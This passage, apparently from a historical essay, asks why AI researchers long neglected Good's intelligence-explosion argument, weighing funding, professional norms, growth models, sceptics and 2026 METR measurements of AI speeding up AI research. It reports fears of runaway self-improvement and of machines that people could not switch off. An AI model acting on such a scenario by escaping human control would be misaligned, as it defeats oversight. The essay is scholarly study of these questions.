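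Researchers still made grand and alarming claims during the boom. Feigenbaum raised money by warning about Japan, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" to build knowledge systems. The American government sponsored an industrial consortium to meet the Japanese threat. The consortium paid for Cyc, a project in which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat planned to give a program so much everyday knowledge that it could learn the rest by reading and even invent new rules of thumb. Sponsors would therefore pay for a limited kind of self-improvement, and they responded to danger when it came from a rival country and they could buy a remedy. This supports the weaker claim that sponsors influenced which dangers researchers talked about. Good had made a similar pitch in 1965, when he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but hardly anyone in the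 field took it up.

### Britain and the United States

British researchers lost much of their support for basic AI after 1973 and regained it ten years later under the Alvey programme, while DARPA's payments to the main American laboratories never fell by much. If funding cuts were the reason researchers wrote so little about recursive self-improvement, British researchers should have written much less about it than Americans in the 1970s and returned to it under Alvey.

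Michie, whose laboratory was Lighthill's main target, was the subject's most persistent advocate in the mid-1970s. He kept trying to arrange a second meeting while his American colleagues, whose funding was safer, lost interest. The three forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection from 1971 to 1992 all came from researchers in the United States, but three are too few to show that DARPA's generous funding was the reason. Muehlhauser's sources include no British forecast resulting from the Alvey programme.

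Michie had lost his influence by the time British money returned. Lighthill wrote to the research council in November 1982 that the change of direction after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was defending his own work, so his account of the benefits is somewhat suspect. But if he was right about Michie, the cuts harmed the subject in Britain more than one would conclude from counting forecasts, because they weakened the one senior researcher who kept raising it.

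### Secure professors and people who needed grants

If funding discouraged the subject, people with secure incomes should have spoken more freely than those who depended on grants. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had helped build up the Edinburgh department, is a good test. He held a Royal Society research professorship from 1968 until he retired in 1988. He could have defended long-range work on machine intelligence without risking his salary, but he sided with Lighthill. According to Bushell, he had always regarded AI as a tool for understanding the brain, and he preferred to be known as a cognitive scientist.

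One man's opinion proves little, but other people with secure jobs behaved in much the same way. The company employees at Serbelloni did not depend on research councils, yet they signed the same cautious conclusion as the professors. McCarthy and Minsky had permanent posts and Turing Awards, and by the early 1980s they were giving journalists time estimates that spanned several centuries. However, even professors with permanent posts needed sponsors to pay for computers and students. In Edinburgh, competition for equipment helped cause the quarrels that split Longuet-Higgins from Michie.

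Some of the people who wrote about the intelligence explosion, such as Vinge and the members of the 1990s mailing lists, were less exposed to pressure from AI's sponsors, as the explanation predicts. The main exception is Moravec, who worked on robots, which had lost favour with DARPA in the 1970s, at one of the three universities that had depended most on DARPA's money. He still published *Mind Children* in 1988, just as the boom was collapsing.

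Lack of money did hold the subject back more directly, because no sponsor considered it part of its job. The £4,000 that Michie requested in 1973 would have paid for 317 days of work at Lighthill's daily rate, about eight times the time Lighthill spent on his report. Hardly anyone could make a career of the subject until private donors began to support such research on a larger scale after 2009. That helps to explain why there was no research programme, but not why salaried professors with a few free weeks did not write papers about Good's argument, which they could have done without a grant.

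## The view that professional norms kept the subject out

A salaried professor could have written about Good's intelligence explosion argument without a grant, but the paper might have damaged his reputation. AI was a young field, and many people doubted that it was a science. According to the sociological explanation, AI researchers protected their standing by avoiding subjects that made them look foolish, and their students learned to do the same, without anyone having to ban those subjects.

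### How scientists draw boundaries

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists convince the public that their own work is science and a rival's is not. They emphasise whichever features of science the rival seems to lack. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more money and teaching posts for scientists, called science practical and factual when he compared it with religion, but when he compared it with engineering he called it theoretical and said it needed no practical use to justify it. Gieryn does not think Tyndall was dishonest, because science has all these features and Tyndall only chose which to emphasise.

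Scientists can also use boundaries to exclude people who call themselves scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the phrenologist George Combe claimed that he could judge character from the bumps on people's skulls. His critics replied that his theories were too vague to test and that he appealed to popular audiences instead of experts. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

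People could make similar complaints about the intelligence explosion, which was vague and eventually had a popular following. Combe's critics were right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character, so evidence that a profession excluded an idea does not show that the idea deserved better. Combe's exclusion left a record of refused posts, halls and sessions, which is the kind of evidence to look for in the case of AI.

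Scientists sometimes draw a boundary to avoid blame. In 1982 American officials worried that the Soviet military was exploiting American research. A National Academy of Sciences panel answered that basic university research was quite separate from the technology the Soviets were acquiring, so there was no need to restrict what universities published. McCarthy's remark in 1973 that the main danger was "the bad guys" using AI successfully similarly places the danger with the users rather than the researchers. The remark may still have been his honest technical judgement.

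AI was small enough for a few people to set its boundaries. In a 1982 study, the sociologist James Fleck described an AI "establishment", a small network of researchers based mainly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. They controlled much of the money, computing and training that newcomers needed. If they thought a subject was disreputable, a student who wanted to work on it had few other places to go. McCarthy, a leading member of this group, accepted sociological studies of science in principle. In a draft book review, *An other try at reviewing the question of Artificial Intelligence* (1988), he agreed that a science's development can depend on the social climate, its supporting institutions and its researchers' ideology.

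The AI researcher Drew McDermott gave the clearest admission that AI researchers felt insecure. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". When critics said it had crossed the border, researchers became defensive, "folding the cloak of Science about us". In private they were proud of their willingness to explore weird ideas, which McDermott considered the only way to make progress.

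If McDermott was right, the field's publications don't reliably show what its members discussed among themselves. That would fit the 1992 workshop on building "a machine that thinks", where most attendees apparently accepted a forecast that hardly anyone was publishing. However, McDermott was writing about AI as a whole, and many of the weird ideas he had in mind probably had nothing to do with machines that design machines.

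### The *Life* article

Researchers had good reason to fear publicity. In 1970 *Life* magazine sent a journalist to see Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that planned its own movements. The resulting article, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky said the machine would then educate itself and reach genius level within a few months, and that a few months after that "its powers will be incalculable". Other researchers reportedly thought his timetable might be wishful and asked for 15 years.

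The article also gave a mass readership a fairly complete version of Good's argument. According to Darrach, the researchers at Project MAC reasoned that once a computer could program a computer, another would soon design and build a machine far more intelligent than itself, "and so on indefinitely". Darrach quoted Minsky as fearing that "the spiral could get out of control". Asked why people could not unplug the machine, Minsky supposedly answered that switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the machines might keep people as pets if people were lucky.

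The researchers were furious about the article, and Muehlhauser collected several of their complaints. Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project, said Darrach had described hurrying after the robot from office to office, although the group was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for him. He also said many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he still called the forecast "made up". Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and thought Shakey could explore the moon for months, though according to the historian Daniel Crevier the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

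Because of these errors, the article is poor evidence of what Minsky expected in 1970, and its remarks about control are nearly as doubtful as its dates. The reasoning about self-improvement is more likely to be his, because he had published a similar argument in *Scientific American* four years earlier. His colleagues therefore saw an argument he held printed beside a forecast he disowned, in an article they considered dishonest, so anyone who repeated the argument afterwards risked reminding people of the article.

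The embarrassment did not silence researchers immediately. The Serbelloni meeting took place two years later, and Michie described its discussions in *Nature* the year after that. In the complaints Muehlhauser quotes, people object to false reporting but do not reject the idea that machines might improve themselves. The article probably made researchers more careful with journalists, but there is little sign that it changed what they thought was worth studying.

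### Discipline about forecasts

Researchers were also learning to be careful about what they promised. At AAAI's 1984 conference, McDermott chaired a panel on whether expectations had risen too high, which was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He asked the audience to imagine that within five years DARPA's self-driving vehicles had failed, Japan had given up its Fifth Generation project and every start-up had collapsed. In this scenario, nobody could get money for AI, and everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". He said some people already called this an "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but wanted researchers to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

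Roger Schank of Yale told the audience that ten years earlier his colleague Eugene Charniak had kept telling him he was promising too much. Schank had answered that the problems were fun and that he thought he could solve them in ten years. He now admitted that he had not solved them and might not solve them in fifty years.

The promises that worried the panel were mostly about what companies and the armed forces could expect to buy. Good's argument does not depend on a date, so a careful researcher could have explained what would follow if machines learned to design machines, without promising that they would. McCarthy had done this by giving a range of five to 500 years. But a sponsor tired of broken promises may not have noticed the "if", and researchers had reason to avoid that risk.

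The panel did hear a request to discuss danger. Mitchell Waldrop, who covered AI for *Science*, had just served with Minsky as an adviser at a seminar run by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Waldrop had found the public's exaggerated fears as striking as its exaggerated hopes, and he urged researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He argued that people who expected physicists to be concerned about arms control and chemists about toxic waste could reasonably expect AI researchers to consider the human effects of their work.

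Waldrop used "Frankenstein" for the fear of being replaced and losing one's job. He also mentioned surveillance and the feeling of being a cog in a faceless machine. Schank spoke next and called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He was more worried about what company presidents would tell the Secretary of Defense when their AI groups disappointed them. Good's question about machines that design their successors did not come up in this exchange, even though the discussion was about the field's public image and a journalist was asking for a position on danger.

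Researchers followed the rule against overclaiming only loosely. A history of AI's booms in Technology's Stories describes the promises made during the first two as numerous, rarely kept and "absolutely essential" to the field's funding. Many of the British specialists whom Galanos interviewed also admitted to exaggerating. When a bold forecast could raise money, people often made it despite the rule. A forecast of an intelligence explosion carried the same risk of ridicule but had no obvious sponsor, so researchers had less reason to break the rule.

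### Working programs and separate specialities

Researchers in AI also learned that the surest way to make a contribution was to build a program that did something new. McCarthy thought this had gone too far. In *Comments on "The State of Technology in Artificial Intelligence"* (1977), he compared a survey of the field to a scene in a Western where villains make a man dance by shooting at his feet. Each one-paragraph accomplishment was another leap, made in response to a demand for the last fiscal year's breakthroughs. He thought this style of writing had evolved "by survival of the fittest". If he was right, sponsors had helped to create the norm, so its effect is hard to separate from that of funding.

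Schank made a related complaint at the 1984 panel. He had heard that the conference was accepting only completed scientific work, with "no new unformed ideas". He had not served on the programme committee that year and said he did not know whether the story was true, so his remark is evidence of a rumour more than of a policy. He also worried that newcomers would think a doctorate meant "building another expert system". By these standards Good's paper was unfinished, since he had no program and did not say how to measure the rate of improvement.

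The field was meanwhile dividing into specialities. Nilsson, quoted by Muehlhauser, says that researchers turned from general problem-solvers to expert programs during the 1970s, partly because general systems were very hard to build. Galanos similarly describes how the vision of machines that think like people narrowed to a much more restricted technology. He reports that the specialists he interviewed agreed only that they disagreed about what AI is.

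A paper about what might follow human-level AI did not belong to vision, planning, language or any other speciality. An editor would have struggled to choose a referee, and the referee would have had no program to run and no results to compare. This is a good explanation for why the field's journals published so few articles on the subject, even by people who took it seriously. It also helps explain why the 2008 AGI conference mattered, since it was meant for questions about general intelligence.

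The norm had exceptions, however. McCarthy wrote influential papers about logic and common sense without a working program, and his colleagues valued them because he stated problems precisely enough for others to work on. Researchers who wanted to discuss an intelligence explosion could have tried the same, for example by modelling how quickly successive improvements become harder. Solomonoff published such a model in 1985, but in a management journal, and few AI researchers followed him.

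### Answering Dreyfus and Weizenbaum

The critics whom AI researchers had to answer in public made quite different arguments from Good's. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that AI was on the way to general intelligence at all. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, compared what researchers had forecast with what their programs could do. The title was itself boundary-work, since it put AI outside science.

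Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus reported that the chess program Simon wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Yet by 1959 one philosopher was already saying machines could play a good game, and Wiener believed they could match masters into the middle game. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program that proved theorems in geometry, also made a prediction that failed. In 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later.

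Dreyfus thought that researchers in each area had solved the easy problems first and mistaken this for steady progress. He argued that people rely on a vague awareness of many cues at once, the ability to tell the essential from the incidental, and a tolerance for ambiguity. He held that nobody could program a digital computer to reproduce these abilities. Muehlhauser considers this the most substantial critique of the period and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time.

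Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote a hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of assuming that no algorithm could do a job if Dreyfus himself could not imagine how it would work. Papert said the essay had to be long to show that such errors were more than occasional. Some people had told him that refuting the charges against Simon was irrelevant, since others really had made false claims about AI. Papert defended Simon anyway, treating the matter as one of morality as well as logic.

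Weizenbaum objected on moral grounds. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as those of a judge or a psychotherapist, even if computers could perform them. In his review, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy called it "moralistic and incoherent". Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT, so he was harder to dismiss as an outsider than Dreyfus was.

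AI researchers defending their field had to argue that machines could be intelligent and that trying to build such machines was legitimate. Good agreed with them on both points, so they did not need to refute him. They also had a reason not to quote him, since Dreyfus could have added an ultraintelligent machine to his list of extravagant forecasts, and Weizenbaum could have used it as another argument for restraint. This motive is plausible, but Papert and McCarthy had plenty to say against the two critics without bringing up Good.

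These disputes also diverted attention from a point on which Dreyfus and Good were closer than their conclusions suggest. Dreyfus allowed that computers "of an entirely different sort", modelled on the brain, might achieve what digital programs could not. Good had in mind a neural network, which was closer to that sort of machine, so a reader could accept most of what Dreyfus wrote about the programs of 1965 and still take Good's argument seriously. But Dreyfus and the researchers were arguing about whether the existing approach would succeed, and they seldom discussed what would follow if it did.

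### The label "science fiction"

The subject was long associated with science fiction. In a 1964 *Fortune* article, Burck described the fear of thinking machines by mentioning the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids in "the bombastic pages of today's science-fiction magazines". Good complained in 1965 that people rarely made his point outside science fiction. Darrach wrote that after hearing Minsky's supposed forecast, he smiled as people do when they realise that a clever piece of science fiction has taken them in. In 2009 the AAAI panel traced much of the excitement to a futurist's book and a forthcoming film.

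The label has a reasonable argument behind it. Burck pointed out that the fear of human creations turning on their makers is far older than computers. People would therefore find stories about rebellious machines exciting whether or not real machines were dangerous, so the stories' popularity is not evidence of either danger or safety. Good's argument starts from the claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that claim does not depend on fiction. Burck himself thought that computers were giving the old fears "a reality and immediacy no other invention ever has".

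Science fiction did not especially embarrass the founders of AI. Minsky advised at Asimov's seminar, and McCarthy's complaint in his 1972 letter was that the genre's robots were not intelligent enough. The science fiction label may have had more influence on younger researchers, for whom looking eccentric was a greater risk. It also became harder to avoid once Vinge, a novelist, was the best-known advocate of recursive self-improvement.

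### Evidence from careers

If professional norms kept the subject out, some researchers should remember being penalised for breaking them, but there is little first-hand testimony that talk of general AI harmed anyone's career in the 1990s or 2000s. The specialists Galanos interviewed between 2017 and 2019 said that hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than it could deliver. He distinguishes "romantic" researchers, who want to advance AI as a science in the traditional way, from those who adapt their proposals to whatever governments want to fund. These interviews support the view that grand claims did harm, but they took place after interest in AI had revived, and they describe harm to research programmes more than to individuals.

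Testimony that the norm discouraged people might be missing even if it did discourage them. A student who dropped the subject after a supervisor showed mild disapproval would have written no paper about it and might not have remembered the incident. A student who had never found the subject interesting would have written no paper either, so the lack of testimony does little to show whether the norm discouraged people or merely matched their own preferences.

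The known careers of the subject's advocates look quite different from Combe's. Michie's plans for further meetings failed because he could not find money or participants, and no scientific society is known to have forbidden them. Moravec was still at Carnegie Mellon in 1993, five years after he published *Mind Children*. Good published his argument in *Advances in Computers*, and Vinge spoke at AAAI's applications conference in 2010. The 2009 panel comes closest to exclusion, since it assessed the intelligence explosion without any of the idea's leading advocates, but it met at the end of the period and cannot explain the decades before.

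### Whom the norms bound

The people who spoke most freely about superhuman machines had secure careers. Minsky, McCarthy and Simon had permanent posts and great prestige, and Michie led a major laboratory when he organised the Serbelloni meeting. The explanation predicts this, because professional norms most constrain people who still need jobs, grants and good references.

The places where these researchers discussed the subject also fit this view. Minsky wrote about self-improving programs in a popular magazine, McCarthy discussed them in a private letter, and Moravec put his forecasts in a book. McAllester, a member of the AAAI panel, described his "AI Chain Reaction" in a conversation that Fortnow reported on his blog. Michie wrote for scientists in general in *Nature*. None of these statements had to get past a referee at an AI journal. The norms therefore seem to have governed what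 counted as a research contribution far more than what researchers could say.

This is a problem for the explanation because the senior researchers set the norms. The members of Fleck's establishment trained many of the field's students and had great influence over its conferences and journals. If Minsky or McCarthy had thought the intelligence explosion was a promising research topic, either could have given it to a doctoral student and protected the student from ridicule. They protected plenty of other unfashionable work. Their failure to promote this topic needs a different explanation, such as McCarthy's belief that nobody yet knew enough to begin.

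Norms could still explain why younger researchers did not take up a question that their seniors had put aside. If they only needed a sign that the subject was acceptable, the few pages on it at the end of Russell and Norvig's textbook should have helped from 1995 onwards, but AI journals had still published very little on the intelligence explosion by 2010. Those pages may not have been enough to reassure a student who also needed a supervisor, a referee and eventually a job.

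## The view that the argument deserved little attention

Senior researchers such as Minsky and McCarthy could have made the intelligence explosion a respectable topic, but they may have left it alone because it was a bad one. On this view, researchers had reason to ignore Good's argument even if they didn't fear sponsors or ridicule, because his dramatic claim gave them nothing to measure.

### What Good left out

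Good defined the ultraintelligent machine by comparing it with people, so we can rank it above them but cannot say how far above. He also gave no reason to think that each improvement would be as easy to find as the last.

A small growth model shows how much depends on this. The model is not Good's, since he wrote no equations for the explosion, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a common way to represent the feedback from AI to AI research. Let I stand for intelligence on some scale, and suppose that it rises at the rate

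dI/dt = kI^r

The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent r describes how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains, because doubling I multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r. With I starting at 1 and k equal to 1, intelligence would double in one unit of time if it kept rising at its starting rate.

If r = 0.5, the solution is I = (1 + t/2)². Intelligence reaches 4 after two units of time and 36 after ten, but each doubling takes about 40% longer than the one before. If r = 1, the solution is I = e^t, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes 0.69 units. If r = 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t). Successive doublings take a half, a quarter and an eighth of a unit, and so on, so intelligence becomes infinite at t = 1.

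| r | Time to reach I = 10 | Time to reach I = 100 | Time to reach I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Good's reasoning supports only the claim that a more intelligent designer makes faster progress, which is true in all three cases. He gave no reason to prefer r = 2 to r = 0.5. Even exponential growth need not feel like an explosion. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, where the balance grows exponentially without ever making the owner suddenly rich.

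Intelligence also has no agreed scale. Measuring it by the logarithm of I turns exponential growth into a straight line. Ord points out that this happens with chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. But taking logarithms does not remove the infinity when r = 2, since the logarithm of I also becomes infinite at t = 1. The lack of an agreed scale therefore weakens the claim of exponential growth more than the claim that intelligence would become infinite in a finite time.

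### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked for decades on the mathematics of inductive inference, made an early attempt to supply the missing equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out a series of milestones, beginning with a general theory of problem solving that he thought was between one and 50 years away. The journal *Human Systems Management* published the article in a special issue on AI. His equations begin much later, when machines with roughly human ability can do as much computer science as the whole human profession:

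dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including the machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is annual spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy, at starting prices, capacity equal to the human community's each year. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years, which he took to be the normal pace.

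Cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers, and they make computing cheaper still. Solomonoff combined the two equations into one:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates and the community grows as in the case r = 2. Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.62 years if R was 1, after 11.11 years if R was 0.1 and after 21.51 years if R was 0.01. (Solving the equation gives times about 0.1 years shorter.) Spending a hundredth as much would therefore make the wait less than five times as long.

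In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If costs kept halving every four years, the price would fall to about $100 million in forty years. Spending another $10 million a year would then bring the infinity in his equations about 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought the community could still grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

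The result depends on Solomonoff's assumption that twice as many researchers would always cut costs twice as fast. If each halving of cost instead takes twice as much research as the last, the same equations produce exponential growth and no infinity. If each halving takes more than twice as much, growth is slower than exponential. Solomonoff knew this assumption was the weak point, and wrote that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

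His model also leaves out the central part of Good's argument, because its machines become cheaper and more numerous but not more intelligent. Chalmers later distinguished this kind of "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion and noted that either could happen without the other. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that one large machine would achieve far more than separate researchers with the same total capacity, since its parts could share ideas in full detail, but he did not add this to the equations. Still, he stated his assumptions precisely enough for a critic to change one and calculate how the result would differ.

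### The sceptics and the replies

Thirty years later, the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in detail against the explosion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that they would then improve exponentially. AI systems usually gain quickly at first and slowly later, he argued, so a machine might improve itself forever without getting far. For example, if intelligence starts at 1 and successive gains are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, it never exceeds 2. The growth model above cannot represent this case, because in that model intelligence eventually passes every level whatever the value of r. In this respect the model favours Good's argument.

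Walsh also argued that being good at a task differs from being able to improve one's ability to learn, and that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. Deep learning had recently improved speech recognition and computer vision, but people, not the speech recognition programs, had made every advance in its algorithms. He added that speed alone would not help, because a dog that thinks faster still cannot play chess.

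In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) called Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive". They cited Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think a million times faster than a person, which would let it do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. Such speed would not help the dog in Walsh's example, but it matters a great deal for a machine that can already do research. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) answered Walsh point by point. He had made similar objections a year before Walsh, but still leaned towards thinking that the singularity would happen.

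The AI researcher François Chollet objected to the idea that intelligence is a property of a brain or program. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he wrote that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our environment limits us more than our brains do. On this view, most human ability is stored in civilisation, so one very clever machine could not start an intelligence explosion alone. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expected progress to remain linear. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answered that Go programs had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but it supports rapid progress in general more than Good's feedback loop.

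In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that sixty years after Good's paper there were "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. He said that experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that human teams had conceived every major new design of 2023 to 2025. He also calculated that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although spending on research rose several times over.

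The test scores are weak evidence because gains must shrink as models approach the maximum of 100%. The sixty years are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Good predicted what would follow once a machine could design machines better than people can, and for most of that time no program could contribute much to the design of programs. Still, Good's dates were wrong, and El Louadi was right that believers had no example to point to.

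Chalmers had defended a more modest claim in 2010. He argued that there would be machines more intelligent than any person, and that these would lead to machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for this, and made exceptions in case disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stopped it. His conclusion does not require infinite or even exponential growth. In the model, intelligence reaches 100 even if r = 0.5, though it takes about four times as long as with r = 1.

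The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) had complained that Chalmers refused in a talk to define the levels of intelligence he was comparing. In the article he defined them by comparison with people, and granted that critics might deny there is any single property to compare. He still thought the argument worth studying, because even a small chance of such an event would justify thinking about how to influence it, and because the argument raised hard questions about intelligence and value. He called academic resistance to the subject "a shame". These are good reasons for a philosopher, who needs only time to think, to study the argument, but weaker grounds for saying that an AI laboratory in 1975 should have given up other work.

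Ord's analysis supports the sceptics on one important point. The growth model treats improvement as continuous, but designing and training a new system takes time. If r = 2 and each generation takes one unit of time, intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extremely fast, but intelligence is only 2 when the continuous model reaches infinity. Ord proved that such growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this very unlikely, because every way of improving AI seems to need some minimum time.

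If AI takes over AI research, he expects progress instead to speed up as machines replace people, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off near some limit. This does not reassure him, because even running the same research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year. The matter could therefore deserve more than a little attention even if the sceptics are right that intelligence will not grow without limit.

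### Measurements from late 2026

A year after El Louadi wrote, researchers had some evidence about the first step of the process. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

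The uncertainty is large. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check the best evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what the assessors had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

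Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Progress depends on computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter about equally and the experiments do not speed up, the required increase in labour is roughly the square of that factor, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra put the present figure at perhaps ten times.

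Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. However, METR (2026) had warned in May that such surveys are hard to interpret, partly because people struggle to give calibrated answers. Output counts can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

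If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, AI was speeding up AI research substantially, which El Louadi had said nobody had observed. But on the same estimate, ten times the labour was producing only twice the progress, the kind of diminishing return Walsh had described. An explosion would require each gain in the models to increase research labour enough to overcome these diminishing returns. Cotra thinks this could happen, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Ord warns that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may change later.

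In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Salvaggio doubts that the benchmarks measure the right abilities. Developers train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, then test them on similar tasks. This method works well for code but not for choosing a research question. He cites a study from the same summer in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not change course when an approach had plainly failed. METR likewise said that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might come soon.

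Such measurements show that Good's argument had some substance, but nobody could have made them between 1965 and 2009. A researcher who doubted the argument in 1975 had to judge it on its reasoning alone, which had a large gap.

### The objection from present harms

El Louadi also argues that fear of superintelligence distracts people from harms already visible, such as lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He draws on the critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, and adds that such fears help the largest companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety. A person could accept this objection and still think an intelligence explosion is possible.

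Everitt and colleagues defend studying distant machines with a common argument, that a city may sensibly build to withstand an earthquake even if one is unlikely. This shows that improbable dangers deserve some attention, but it does not address the complaint that attention is scarce. A better reply is that people can often study distant and more immediate dangers together. Michie's group at Serbelloni discussed political surveillance alongside machines that nobody could control, and Walsh wanted people to plan for AI's effects on work and war whether or not runaway self-improvement ever happened.

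The objection also fits the 2020s better than the earlier period. Before 2009, too few people worked on the intelligence explosion to have drawn much effort away from other work. There is also little sign that AI researchers were focused on present harms instead, since Waldrop was still urging them in the 1980s to consider the human effects of their work.

### Why so few rebuttals?

Academics often answer arguments they consider weak. Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* within five months, and Papert wrote at length against Dreyfus. A journal symposium on Chalmers's article about the intelligence explosion drew 26 contributions, some of which discussed the article in detail. Good's paper drew very few such responses from AI researchers, and even the AAAI panel in 2009 expressed scepticism without explaining it.

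A defender of the field could reply that scientists ignore most weak arguments and answer only the ones that are famous or threaten them. Wiener was a celebrity, and Dreyfus was attacking AI researchers' work. Good discussed the intelligence explosion in a few pages of a long paper on memory and neurons, and he left the key step so vague that there was little to refute, which made silence a reasonable response.

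But this defence shows only that researchers had no pressing reason to examine the argument, not that they examined it and found it weak. Anyone with elementary calculus could have written down the growth model in 1966 and asked what value of r was plausible. The few leading researchers known to have thought about the subject did not generally find the argument weak. Minsky had published a version of it, and McCarthy accepted in his letter that machines would far surpass people soon after matching them. Samuel did reject it, but because he thought people would always have to show the machine what to do, and he did not raise diminishing returns. Thorstad, writing about the idea's later history, counts Good, Solomonoff and Russell among the important figures in AI who defended it.

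The gap in Good's argument is a sound reason not to have built a large research programme on it, but it does not justify leaving the gap unexamined, particularly after Solomonoff published equations in 1985 that a sceptic could attack. Solomonoff attributed the small number of people working on general theories in AI to the commercial success of expert systems, which he wrote had drawn many bright graduate students away to industrial applications.

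## Was there research to do? Self-improving programs from 1958 to 2009

Researchers could write programs that changed parts of themselves and test whether the changes helped, even though nobody knew how to test Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion directly. They began doing this in the late 1950s, several years before Good published his full argument, and a few were still doing it in 2009.

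### Friedberg's machine

In 1958 R. M. Friedberg described in IBM's research journal a machine designed to learn to write programs. Minsky explained how it worked in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his 1961 survey of the field. The machine simulated a very simple computer. People supplied only a small task, such as computing the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, and otherwise 0), and a verdict on whether each program had succeeded. The machine generated a random program of 64 instructions and ran it. After a success, the instructions in that program became more likely to appear in the same positions in later programs.

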